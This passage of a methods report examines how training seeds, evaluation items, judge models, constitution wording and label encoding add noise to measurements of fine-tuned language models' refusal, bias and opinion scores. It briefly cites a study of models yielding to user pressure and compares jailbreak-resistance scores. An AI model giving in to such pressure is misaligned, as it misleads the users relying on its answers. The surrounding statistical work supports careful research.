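Training can amplify very small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to networks early in training and found that otherwise identical runs reliably diverged. Among other checks, they blended the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and measured the error of each blend. Higher error in the blends than in the original networks indicates that the two networks settled on separate solutions. This sensitivity to small changes fell quickly as training went on. Two arms with different constitutions differ starting with the first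 batch of examples, when training is most sensitive, and they differ by much more than a tiny change to a few weights.

Longer training does not necessarily reduce the variation between runs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found similar variance in performance after 50 epochs and after 2,000, although average accuracy differed by up to about two points.

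To test how much behaviour is preserved when a seed is repeated, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more with the same initial weights and data order, then applied the usual safety training. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates on individual prompts, correcting for the limited number of responses.

| What the two models shared | Correlation across prompts |
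|---|---|
| The same trained base model | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed and data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Reusing the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the similarity that came from sharing the trained base model. The two new runs used the same hardware and software, but their models correlated at only 0.851. In further runs, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

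These reruns repeated pretraining, which lasted for 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and gave small differences a long time to grow. Fine-tuning is much shorter, so repeating the seed may reproduce more of the result. However, the two arms of a comparison use different data, unlike the reruns.

Even if a shared seed helps, one pair of runs cannot show how much, because the measured gap is the treatment effect plus the difference between the two run shifts. A three-point gap could be a three-point treatment effect with equal run shifts, or no treatment effect with run shifts that differ by three points.

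If σ_R is 2 points and each arm has one run, uncorrelated run shifts contribute 2.8 points to the standard deviation of the gap. A correlation of 0.5 between the shifts would reduce that contribution to 2.0 points, which is still substantial.

The scores from Mendi and Bent show how much a gap can vary between pairs trained with different seeds. Matching the two rewards by seed number gives differences of +0.034, +0.180 and −0.047. A team that trained only one pair could have found a small benefit from the bonus, a large benefit or a disadvantage, depending on the seed. The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.115, compared with the 0.094 expected if the matched runs were unrelated, so there is no sign that matching reduced the noise. Three pairs are too few to tell whether it does so in general. Sharing seeds within each pair takes no extra effort and may help, so it is sensible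 to do so while repeating the comparison with several seeds.

### How far a measured floor carries over

A noise figure measured on one base model may not hold for another. Among the 150 models of Chang and colleagues, two models with the same base model but different safety-training seeds correlated at 0.984 across prompts, on average over the 25 data recipes. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the base models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the pretraining data also differed.

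The correlation of 0.984 is consistent with the finding that the safety-training seed shifts the average non-refusal rate by about two points, because a correlation is unaffected by any shift that applies equally to all prompts. A new safety-training seed mostly made a model somewhat more or less likely to refuse prompts in general, while a new pretraining run also changed which prompts it refused.

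When two arms start from the same base model, anything that model adds equally to both scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The treatment's effect may still depend on the base model, however many runs each arm has. Suppose a public constitution mainly affects how a model handles requests for medical advice. It could lower the refusal rate of a base model that tends to refuse such requests and have no effect on one that already answers them.

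The differences between base models also persisted when the safety data changed. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of three base models with examples from other public datasets. Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.178 after training on the new data and by 0.175 after training on the original data. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that versions of a base model that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining data refused differently after identical further training. Even a minor update to a base model may therefore require new measurements.

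Run-to-run variation can also depend on the base model. σ_R was about ten times as large for one of Jordan's two BERT models as for the other. Kirouane and Petrocheilos accordingly treat it as an assumption that their 7.7-point range applies to other model families. Their Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each word, and they leave open whether this design makes training less stable.

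A noise floor measured on one base model applies only to that model, with the same training recipe and the same score. A team can use it to plan a study on another model, but not to judge whether a gap found there exceeds the noise.

This is a particular problem for research on public input, which often concerns bias, opinions and values, whereas the measurements of fine-tuning noise described above cover refusals, accuracy and the use of reasoning. For bias scores, the clearest evidence comes from different pretraining runs, as in the BERT models of Sellam and colleagues. Itzhak and colleagues (2025), cited by Chang and colleagues, found that cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the instructions used to fine-tune it. If political opinions behave similarly, the effect of public input could be small compared with the differences between base models, but we still wouldn't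 know how much opinions vary between fine-tuning runs on the same base model. A team that wants to claim an effect on bias or opinions has to retrain on its own base model and measure the variation with its own test.

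## Noise from evaluation items, sampled responses and judges

To tell how much retraining changes a bias score, a team first needs to know how precisely it can measure the score of one finished model. That precision depends on the choice of items, the sampling of responses and, if a person or another model grades the answers, the judge.

### The standard error of a score

The usual method comes from Miller, who treats the items in a test as a random sample from a population of possible questions. If the scores on n independent items have variance Var(s), the standard error of their average is √(Var(s)/n). When every answer scores 0 or 1 and the average is p, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, if a model gives biased answers to 30% of 1,000 items, the standard error of that rate is 1.4 percentage points.

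Miller splits this variance in two. Let xᵢ be the average score the model would get on item i over many answers, and σᵢ² the variance of single answers around it. With K response samples per item,

variance of the average score = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n,

where E[σᵢ²] is the average response variance over items. Extra samples shrink the second part but leave Var(x), the variance between items, as it was.

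In Miller's example, answers score 0 or 1 and xᵢ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average response variance is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total variance comes from sampling responses. Taking two samples per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half, but more samples can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

On a multiple-choice test, a team can often avoid sampling by reading the probability the model gives to each option. This does not work if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on the sampled reasoning.

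### Why both models should answer the same items

When two models answer the same items, the team can subtract one score from the other on each item and calculate the standard error from these paired differences. The variance between items becomes

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B).

The covariance is positive when both models find the same items hard or, on a bias test, when the same items draw stereotyped answers from both. If each variance is 1/12 and the correlation is 0.5, ω² is 1/12, half the 1/6 that separate sets of items would give. (Miller's worked example gives 1/9, a reduction of only a third. This appears to be a slip, because the covariance of 1/24 counts twice.)

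Pairing does not reduce response noise, so it helps most when combined with repeated answers. The table continues the example with 1,000 items per model.

| Items | Answers per item | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 1 | 2.2 points |
| Same items | 1 | 2.0 points |
| Different items for each model | 10 | 1.4 points |
| Same items | 10 | 1.1 points |

Wang likewise found that in real evaluations, response sampling usually added more noise to paired differences than the choice of items did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, typical models at about 50% accuracy had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging. The threshold fell to 8 points with either method and to 2–4 points with both.

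Models fine-tuned from one base model may agree even more closely. For such models in Chang and colleagues' study, the correlation across prompts was about 0.98. At that correlation, sampling ten answers per item instead of one would cut the standard error in the example from 1.8 points to 0.6.

For planning, Miller converts the variance into the number of items needed to detect a true gap δ:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

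Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' average response variances. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (the probability of detecting the gap), z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With ω² = 1/12 and no response noise, detecting a 3-point gap requires 727 items. Miller uses ω² = 1/9 and gets 969. Either number of items is enough only to distinguish two finished models.

### Items that share a passage or template

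These formulas assume independent items. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items from the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average s̄, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

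Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. The questions therefore carried roughly as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

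Bias tests often include several versions of the same question. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Huang and colleagues used, builds its questions from templates. A template might describe an older and a younger person and ask which one struggles with computers, and the benchmark varies the people and the phrasing. If a model gives the stereotyped answer to one version, it will probably do so for others.

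With m items per template and a correlation ρ between items from the same template, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose a test has 3,000 items from 100 templates and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 6.8, so the standard error is 2.6 times the naive one and the test is only as precise as one with about 440 independent items. The team needs new templates, because generating more versions from the same 100 would hardly help. At this correlation, they can never give more precision than 500 independent items.

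When two models are compared, ρ has to be the correlation between paired differences. A template that misleads both models equally adds nothing to the gap between them, so the ratio for DROP, which concerns single models, may overstate the problem. But if a public constitution changes only the answers about age, the differences will cluster strongly. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula for such cases.

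### Small tests and many comparisons

The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred items. They found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed items, also perform poorly on small tests. Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones were much more reliable.

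If a model gives no biased answers to 50 items, the estimated variance is zero and the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model is never biased. The Wilson interval, a classical alternative, runs from 0% to 7.1%.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for Wilson intervals, paired tests, resampling of whole clusters and correction for multiple comparisons. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, measuring 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs. Only average scores were public, so the analysis could not use paired tests, which might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

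Correcting for multiple comparisons matters for bias tests that report each social category separately. If two models are equally biased in each of nine categories, a team that runs nine independent tests at the 5% level has a 37% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove response noise. In the example with xᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1, every item with xᵢ above 0.5 would score 1 and every other item 0. The variance between items would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single sample at temperature 1. The team would gain no precision and could no longer reduce the noise by averaging several answers to each item.

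Changing the temperature from 1 to 0 can also bias the score. If xᵢ is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. The bias can be larger in comparisons between models than in single scores. Suppose one model gives a stereotyped one-word answer 60% of the time on every item and another does so 90% of the time. At temperature 0 both would always give it, so the 30-point gap would vanish. If the rates were 49% and 51%, the gap would grow from 2 points to 100.

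### Opinion questions

Studies of public input often ask models about values or politics, and the form of these questions can shift the answers considerably. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested a small model both by fine-tuning it for demographic groups and by prompting it to answer as a member of a group. Reversing the order of the answer options moved the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

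The effect appeared with both methods, so the study attributes it to the base model. If that is right, two arms that share a base model and see the options in the same order should shift by similar amounts, and subtracting one result from the other would remove most of the error. The researchers also presented half of the samples in each order, which gives further protection against the effect.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question, because its models' answers sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation".

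Changing the answer format can alter the gap between two scores as well as the scores themselves. In *MuSeToM* (2026), models judged whether a character had changed a belief. Adding an "uncertain" option lowered the share of "changed" answers from 76.7% to 59.2% for stories with a real cue and from 41.7% to 35.0% for difficult stories without one, so the gap shrank from 35.0 points to 24.2. A gap between two models could shrink in the same way if one of them chose "uncertain" more often.

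When an evaluation uses several paraphrases of a prompt, standard statistical tests can report differences that don't exist. Helm and Priebe (2026) showed this with simulated shoppers in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They gave language models short demographic profiles and asked whether each shopper would buy a product. In one test, they split 50 ways of asking about the same sneakers into two halves, so there was no real difference to find. Under some designs, standard paired tests at the 5% level still reported a difference in more than 80% of trials.

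The tests failed because a phrase that made one shopper more eager to buy tended to affect the others in the same way. Fifty shoppers responding to one phrase are therefore not fifty independent observations. Similarly, one trained model's answers to 2,500 items provide little evidence of how other runs would score.

Helm and Priebe's solution is to calculate one difference per paraphrase, averaged over all shoppers, then flip the signs of these differences at random many times. The p-value is the share of flipped averages at least as large as the observed one. A team could test two fine-tuned models the same way, using one difference between them per paraphrase. Five paraphrases allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and a 5% test needs at least six paraphrases. Helm and Priebe found that, for a fixed budget, more paraphrases almost always gave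 more power than more answers per paraphrase.

### Model judges

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so many teams use another language model to grade them or to choose the better of two. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how repeatable such choices are. GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard benchmark prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. Three repeats of this comparison gave GPT-4.1 mini 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100, but about a fifth of the prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) between any two repeats.

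The score stayed stable because the switches went in both directions. Between the first two repeats, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Like response noise, this kind of judge noise shrinks with more items. But new instructions or a new judge can shift many items in the same direction, and adding items does not reduce that shift.

| Change to the judging | Change in the score | Prompts with a different outcome |
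|---|---|---|
| None (identical repeat) | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Instructions that put accuracy first | 0.5 points | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without written reasoning | 4.1 points | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 points | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 points | 35.0% |

The verdict-only instructions also left out the request to write a reference answer and check for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the 4.1-point shift. The figures for the two other judges come from single trials run several months earlier.

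In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had each of four judges repeat its verdicts on ten models ten times at temperature 0. The chance that two repeats of a verdict disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval, another set of user requests. The choice of prompts mattered more than this instability. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, prompt sampling alone left six of the nine adjacent pairs in the Arena-Hard ranking statistically indistinguishable, and adding the judge's own variation did not increase that number.

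However, the choice of judge could change the models' ranking. Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, though this may be partly because a length limit cut off some answers. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, possibly because it favours its own answers. Ayyagari recommends using more than one judge, with at least five repeats for each.

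Verdicts are less stable when the answers are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 tasks with two answers of similar quality and had two OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the majority. Some of this disagreement may reflect a bias toward whichever answer came first, since the order varied at random. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. A majority vote needed 11 judgements to match the 50-judgement verdict 95% of the time.

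Even a fairly stable judge can be too imprecise to distinguish models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini repeat its judgements ten times on 200 items per task. The resulting 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

A team that needs only the average gap between models can tolerate many unstable verdicts if they cancel out. Unstable verdicts do more harm when they are used as preference labels, as in constitutional training, because they then add to the variation between training runs.

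### Human choices and Elo ratings

People can also choose between two models' answers. Researchers often convert the resulting win rates into Elo ratings, as Huang and colleagues did. On this scale, which comes from chess, a rating advantage of d corresponds to an expected win rate of

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If people make 500 independent choices between two equally good models, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. A win rate of p implies an Elo difference of d = 400 log₁₀[p/(1 − p)], whose slope is 400/[ln(10) × p(1 − p)]. At p = 0.5 the slope is 695, so one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo and the standard error is about 16 Elo. A 95% interval extends roughly 30 Elo in each direction, and a model has to win at least 272 of the 500 choices for the result to differ significantly from an even split. At a win rate of 75%, the standard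 error is 1.9 percentage points but 18 Elo, because the curve is steeper there.

Estimates from real data are usually less precise than this. If 50 people make ten choices each and each person's choices correlate with one another at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9 and the standard error rises to about 21 Elo. If the two models are each compared with the same third model in 500 choices, rather than with each other, the standard error of the difference between them is about 22 Elo.

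Wang also objects to giving each model in an Elo ranking a single error bar, because the precision of a comparison depends on which two models are compared. Two similar models may agree on most prompts, which makes a direct comparison between them precise, while their differences from a third model vary widely from prompt to prompt.

### Noise floors from repeated evaluation

Some researchers use "noise floor" for variation that appears without any retraining. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on counting objects in 1,586 images, with three versions of each question. They repeated each of the 18 combinations of model and version three times and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points. The difference between two single evaluations has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so they treat any gap below 1.93 points (their figure for 1.96 × √2 × 0.70)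 as no difference.

The pooled figure averages over large differences between models. The standard deviation was 0.04 points for GPT-6 Astra on one version of the questions and 1.26 points for Kimi K3 on another. The larger value would put the threshold for Kimi K3 at 3.5 points. Each of these estimates is very uncertain because it comes from three repeats.

Zhang and colleagues state that their threshold covers sampling variation but not variation in implementation, which they did not measure. It also excludes variation from the choice of items, because every repeat used the same images. For a model with 43% accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 1.2 points, well above 0.70. Accuracy also varies with the wording of the question. Replacing "are there" with "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by 6.7 points, more than three times the threshold, although the new phrase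 may also change which objects a person would count.

For collectively fine-tuned models, a threshold from repeated evaluation is only a lower bound on the noise floor, because it tests the same models each time. If repeated evaluation gives a standard deviation of 0.70 points and σ_R is 2 points, the difference between the scores of two models trained on the same public input would have a standard deviation of √2 × √(0.70² + 2²), or 3.0 points. The threshold would then be 5.9 points instead of 1.93. Averaging ten evaluations of each model would reduce it only to 5.6.

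## Rewording the constitution and re-encoding the labels

Retraining on the same data does not show how much the results depend on the way someone turned public input into that data.

### Many training sets from one public input

To write the constitution, organisers decide how much agreement a statement needs to be included, which statements to divide or merge, and how to reword them as instructions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions give researchers much freedom. They set the agreement threshold so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's. They could instead have matched the number of principles, or kept every statement and sampled the popular ones more often in training.

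Merging or splitting principles changes how much weight their ideas get, because the training software draws principles at random. In a constitution of 50 principles, each gets 2% of the draws. If a drafter splits a principle about "thoughtful, truthful and honest" answers into three, the same ideas get 3 of every 52 draws, or 5.8%, which is nearly triple their original weight even though the wording has hardly changed.

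On the label route, the encoding can reverse a preference. Suppose five people rate two responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Response B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |

A wins if the ratings are averaged, but B wins by majority vote. If 4 and 5 both count as "good", B wins by three to two, but if only 5 counts, A wins by two to none. Keeping every rating gives two training pairs with A preferred and three with B preferred.

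Majority voting and keeping every rating also lead DPO to different results. Let m be the margin in favour of B. With the majority vote, the loss −log σ(βm) keeps falling as m grows. With all five pairs, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(βm) − 0.4 log σ(−βm),

which is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.6, or m = 0.41/β. Training then aims for a mild preference for B instead of an ever stronger one.

Some of these choices are arbitrary, such as where to put the boundary between "good" and "not good". Others are political, such as whether to use averaging, which lets two people with strong feelings outweigh three with mild ones, or a majority vote, which doesn't. A rule of this second kind is part of the elicitation method, so a team should report results for each rule separately, as Ali and colleagues did for several ways of handling disagreement, rather than treat the rules as random variants of one another.

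### When a rewrite changes the content

Researchers who paraphrase test questions have written rules for preserving meaning. *BiGrounder* (2026) studies software that finds on-screen elements, such as buttons, from written instructions. It required each rewrite to refer to the same element in different words, at the same level of detail, and checked all the rewrites by hand. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two language models independently judge whether each rewritten question kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. It dropped any rewrite that either model rejected.

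A workable test for rewording a constitution is whether careful readers, given any two responses, would choose the same one under the original principle and the rewrite. The table applies this test to some possible changes.

| Change | Original | Rewrite | Same content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Choose the response that is most respectful | Select whichever response shows the most respect | Yes |
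| Framing | Choose the response that is most reliable | Choose the response that is least unreliable | Yes to a careful reader, though a feedback model may treat them differently |
| Scope | Choose the response that is most accessible to people with disabilities | Choose the response that is most accessible | No |
| Division | One principle about thoughtful, truthful and honest answers | Three separate principles | The ideas are the same but their weight is not |
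| Generality | Several rules against seeking power or self-preservation | Choose the response that is best for humanity | No |

Even converting statements to the "Choose the response that..." format can alter them. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model convert 185 items into principles and then checked the results. They left 88.5% unchanged and corrected the rest, about 21 principles. One of these read "Choose the response that seems like a friend", although the assistant, not the response, was supposed to seem like a friend.

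### Separating wording from training

To measure the effect of wording, a team can fix the list of selected statements and ask several drafters to write a constitution from it separately. Each drafter should write the whole document, because one who phrases every rule as a prohibition may shift them all in the same direction. If many people each reworded a few principles, their small effects would tend to cancel.

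People who wrote none of the versions then compare each one with the original statements. To test whether these checkers notice changes in meaning, the team can mix in a few principles with deliberately altered content. The team should settle the acceptance rule before training, so that nobody rejects a version because of the score it produced. A strict rule excludes the most unusual versions, so σ_W applies only to versions that would pass the same check.

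The team then trains R models on each of the W accepted versions and tests them all on the same items. Let yⱼₖ be the score of run k on wording j, ȳⱼ the average for that wording and ȳ the overall average. Two mean squares separate the sources of variation:

M_R = Σ(yⱼₖ − ȳⱼ)² / [W(R − 1)], which estimates σ_R² + v

M_W = R Σ(ȳⱼ − ȳ)² / (W − 1), which estimates Rσ_W² + σ_R² + v

Here v is the evaluation noise in one model's score, σ_IR²/n + σ_S²/(nK). Subtracting M_R from M_W and dividing by R gives an estimate of σ_W². (On a small test it also picks up some of the wording-by-item variation.)

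The table shows invented bias scores for four wordings with three runs each.

| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafter | 30 | 32 | 34 | 32 |
| Second drafter | 33 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Third drafter | 29 | 31 | 33 | 31 |
| Fourth drafter | 32 | 34 | 36 | 34 |

M_R is 4, so runs on one wording have a standard deviation of 2 points. M_W is 10, so the estimate of σ_W² is (10 − 4)/3 = 2, and σ_W is 1.4 points. The ratio M_W/M_R is 2.5, well below the 4.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. Even if σ_W were equal to σ_R and v were negligible, a study of this size would detect the effect of wording only 43% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that wording does not matter, and the team should report both the estimate of σ_W and an upper limit for it.

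For yes-or-no scores, a logistic model can have the same nested structure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used one to study how often models give in to pressure from a user. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.94 between kinds of pressure and 0.45 between wordings of the same kind.

A team that only wants to compare two bodies of public input does not need to separate σ_W from σ_R. With the values above and 12 runs per arm, wording and training contribute 1.67 to the variance of the gap if each arm has four wordings, but only 1.0 if every run has its own wording. In the second design, the spread among the 12 models in an arm includes both sources, but the team needs 12 acceptable constitutions per arm and cannot tell how much each source contributes. With four wordings, the team has to test the difference using the four wording averages from each arm, because runs on the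 same wording are not independent.

### Experiments that changed the principles

No published study appears to have trained models on several paraphrases of one constitution, so nobody knows how large σ_W is. The closest experiments changed which principles the constitution contained.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* compares two preference models trained on the same questions and response pairs but with different labels. A feedback model labelled the pairs for the specific model using principles about particular traits, such as a stated desire for power, and for the general model using nine principles about the good of humanity. The general model did nearly as well as the specific one on some of the trait tests, but on statements about an AI's identity it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. It did better than the specific model on a separate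 set of harmlessness comparisons. Changing the principles while holding the responses constant therefore raised some scores and lowered others. Because the two sets of principles differed in content, this result does not show what a paraphrase would do.

The researchers wrote that they chose the exact general statements "somewhat arbitrarily". Several overlap, including one about risk to the human race and another about long-term risk to humanity. Because the software drew one principle for each comparison, the labels already mixed several wordings of similar ideas. A team could do this deliberately by writing V versions of the whole constitution and drawing the principle for each comparison from a random version. If the effects of the versions average out, the wording variance falls from σ_W² to about σ_W²/V without extra training runs.

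Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on data labelled with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on data labelled with a subset of 15. They chose the subset by statistically analysing which principles led a judge model to similar choices.

| Test | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 |
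| Misuse (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (higher is better) | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The largest gap is 9.9 points, on jailbreaks, and whether it exceeds the noise depends on σ_R. If σ_R were 2.1 points, as estimated above from the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, the threshold for two single runs would be 5.8 points. If it were 3.9 points, as in the widest case found by Fraser and colleagues, the threshold would be 10.8. The other four gaps are 3 points or less, below both thresholds.

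Kyrychenko and colleagues also studied framing. They had a judge model choose between pairs of responses under each of the 185 principles and compared its choices with people's. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for positively framed principles, a difference of roughly 6 percentage points at the average match rate of 57.8%. But they classified existing principles as positive or negative and did not write each one both ways, so the effect could come from what the positive principles are about rather than their framing.

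The fine-tuned models showed a different pattern. Compared with the baseline, they did best on negatively framed rules about neutrality and caution, and worst on positively framed rules about ethics and rights. Subject and framing are confounded here too, but the difference in pattern is a reason not to predict a trained model's behaviour from a judge's response to the same phrases.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) tested merging in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*. They had models generate thousands of principles for improving their own answers, then grouped similar principles and replaced each group with one representative. Models trained on the representatives mostly did as well as or better than those trained on the full set. This suggests that merging near-duplicates need not harm the general quality of answers, though it could still change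 bias or opinion scores.

### Why prompt tests are no substitute

Studies that reword the prompts of finished models are much more common, and many find small effects. *SCHEDBench* (2026), a test of scheduling problems, found that paraphrasing typically changed the rate of broken constraints by about 3 points. Only one model's rate changed by more than the variation between sampling seeds. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable shift in any of the four models it tested.

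We can infer little about σ_W from these results, because training could amplify a small effect seen on prompts or remove it. A reworded test question affects one answer, while a reworded principle affects the labels on thousands of response pairs, from which the model then generalises. If the new wording flips 3% of the labels in no particular direction, the changes may largely cancel, but if the flips favour refusing, the effect could be substantial and more training data would not remove it.

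*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) trained models with five seeds to report answers in one format, then requested another format in three wordings. Training made the models worse at following the request with four of the seeds and better with the fifth. The direction of the change for each seed was the same under every wording, but all three wordings were introduced after training.

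Research on judge models is more relevant, because in the constitutional method a feedback model labels the training data. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 judge prompts on six features of phrasing, such as how the prompt describes the judge's role, and found that no feature consistently made different judges agree more. There is therefore no known way to phrase a constitution that makes the labels depend less on the choice of feedback model. Measuring how a rewording changes the labels takes little compute. A team can label the same response pairs under each version of its constitution and count how many preferences change, and in which direction. It still has to train models to learn how those changes affect behaviour.

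### When labels contradict one another

Labels can affect the spread between runs as well as the average score. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, to classify 10,000 reviews as positive or negative, then reversed 40% of the labels and trained again with the same three seeds.

| Seed | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with 40% reversed |
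|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% |

The standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.3 to about 37 points. The worst run scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Since an answer counted as correct only if the generated text matched the label, the model from that run may often have produced something other than "positive" or "negative". The untuned model scored 1.1% on the same test.

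Disagreement among participants could produce a similar share of contradictory labels. If 60% of the public prefers one response in every pair, and one person judges each pair, 40% of the labels will go against the majority. Taking a majority vote among a few raters lowers that share, but only slowly as raters are added.

| Raters per pair | Chance that their majority contradicts a 60% public majority |
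|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | About 2% |

There are also reasons to expect a milder effect. Few label sets would be so evenly split on every pair. The researchers' figures for GPT-2 suggest that they reversed the most influential labels, which left that model at 75.5% accuracy, compared with 82.3% when they reversed labels at random. For Llama-2, reversing 20% or 30% of the labels did little damage on this task, though the researchers reported multiple seeds only for the 40% case. Participants who disagree are also not making random errors, since older people, for example, might consistently prefer more formal answers.

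Whether disagreement makes DPO unstable is therefore an open question. A team could test this on its own data by encoding the same ratings in two ways, training several models on each encoding, and comparing the spreads as well as the averages. If σ_R differs between encodings, a noise floor measured with majority votes will not apply to a model trained on every rating.

### How many raters make labels repeatable

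A label set is repeatable if new raters from the same population would produce nearly the same labels. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) measured this by twice repeating a study in which people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. The reliability between the two repetitions was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with the average of 13 ratings per pair.

For averages, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of k raters from the reliability of one, r:

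reliability of k raters = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.574, five raters give a reliability of 0.87. On a more divisive question, with r = 0.2, five raters give only 0.56, and reaching 0.9 takes 36 raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues describe three to five raters per item as common practice.

Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, but a team can estimate reliability by resampling instead. The team draws ratings with replacement within each item, recomputes the labels and compares the new label sets. In the word study, this method gave 0.943 for 13 averaged ratings, close to the 0.940 from actual repetition. High reliability does not mean that people agree, because the average of a divided population can be very stable. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings too.

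Resampling within items assumes that the ratings of different items are independent, which fails when one person rates many of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. In simulated comparisons between two models with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew ratings separately for each item and 0.045 when they drew raters and kept each person's ratings together. In a second dataset, where raters worked in batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500.

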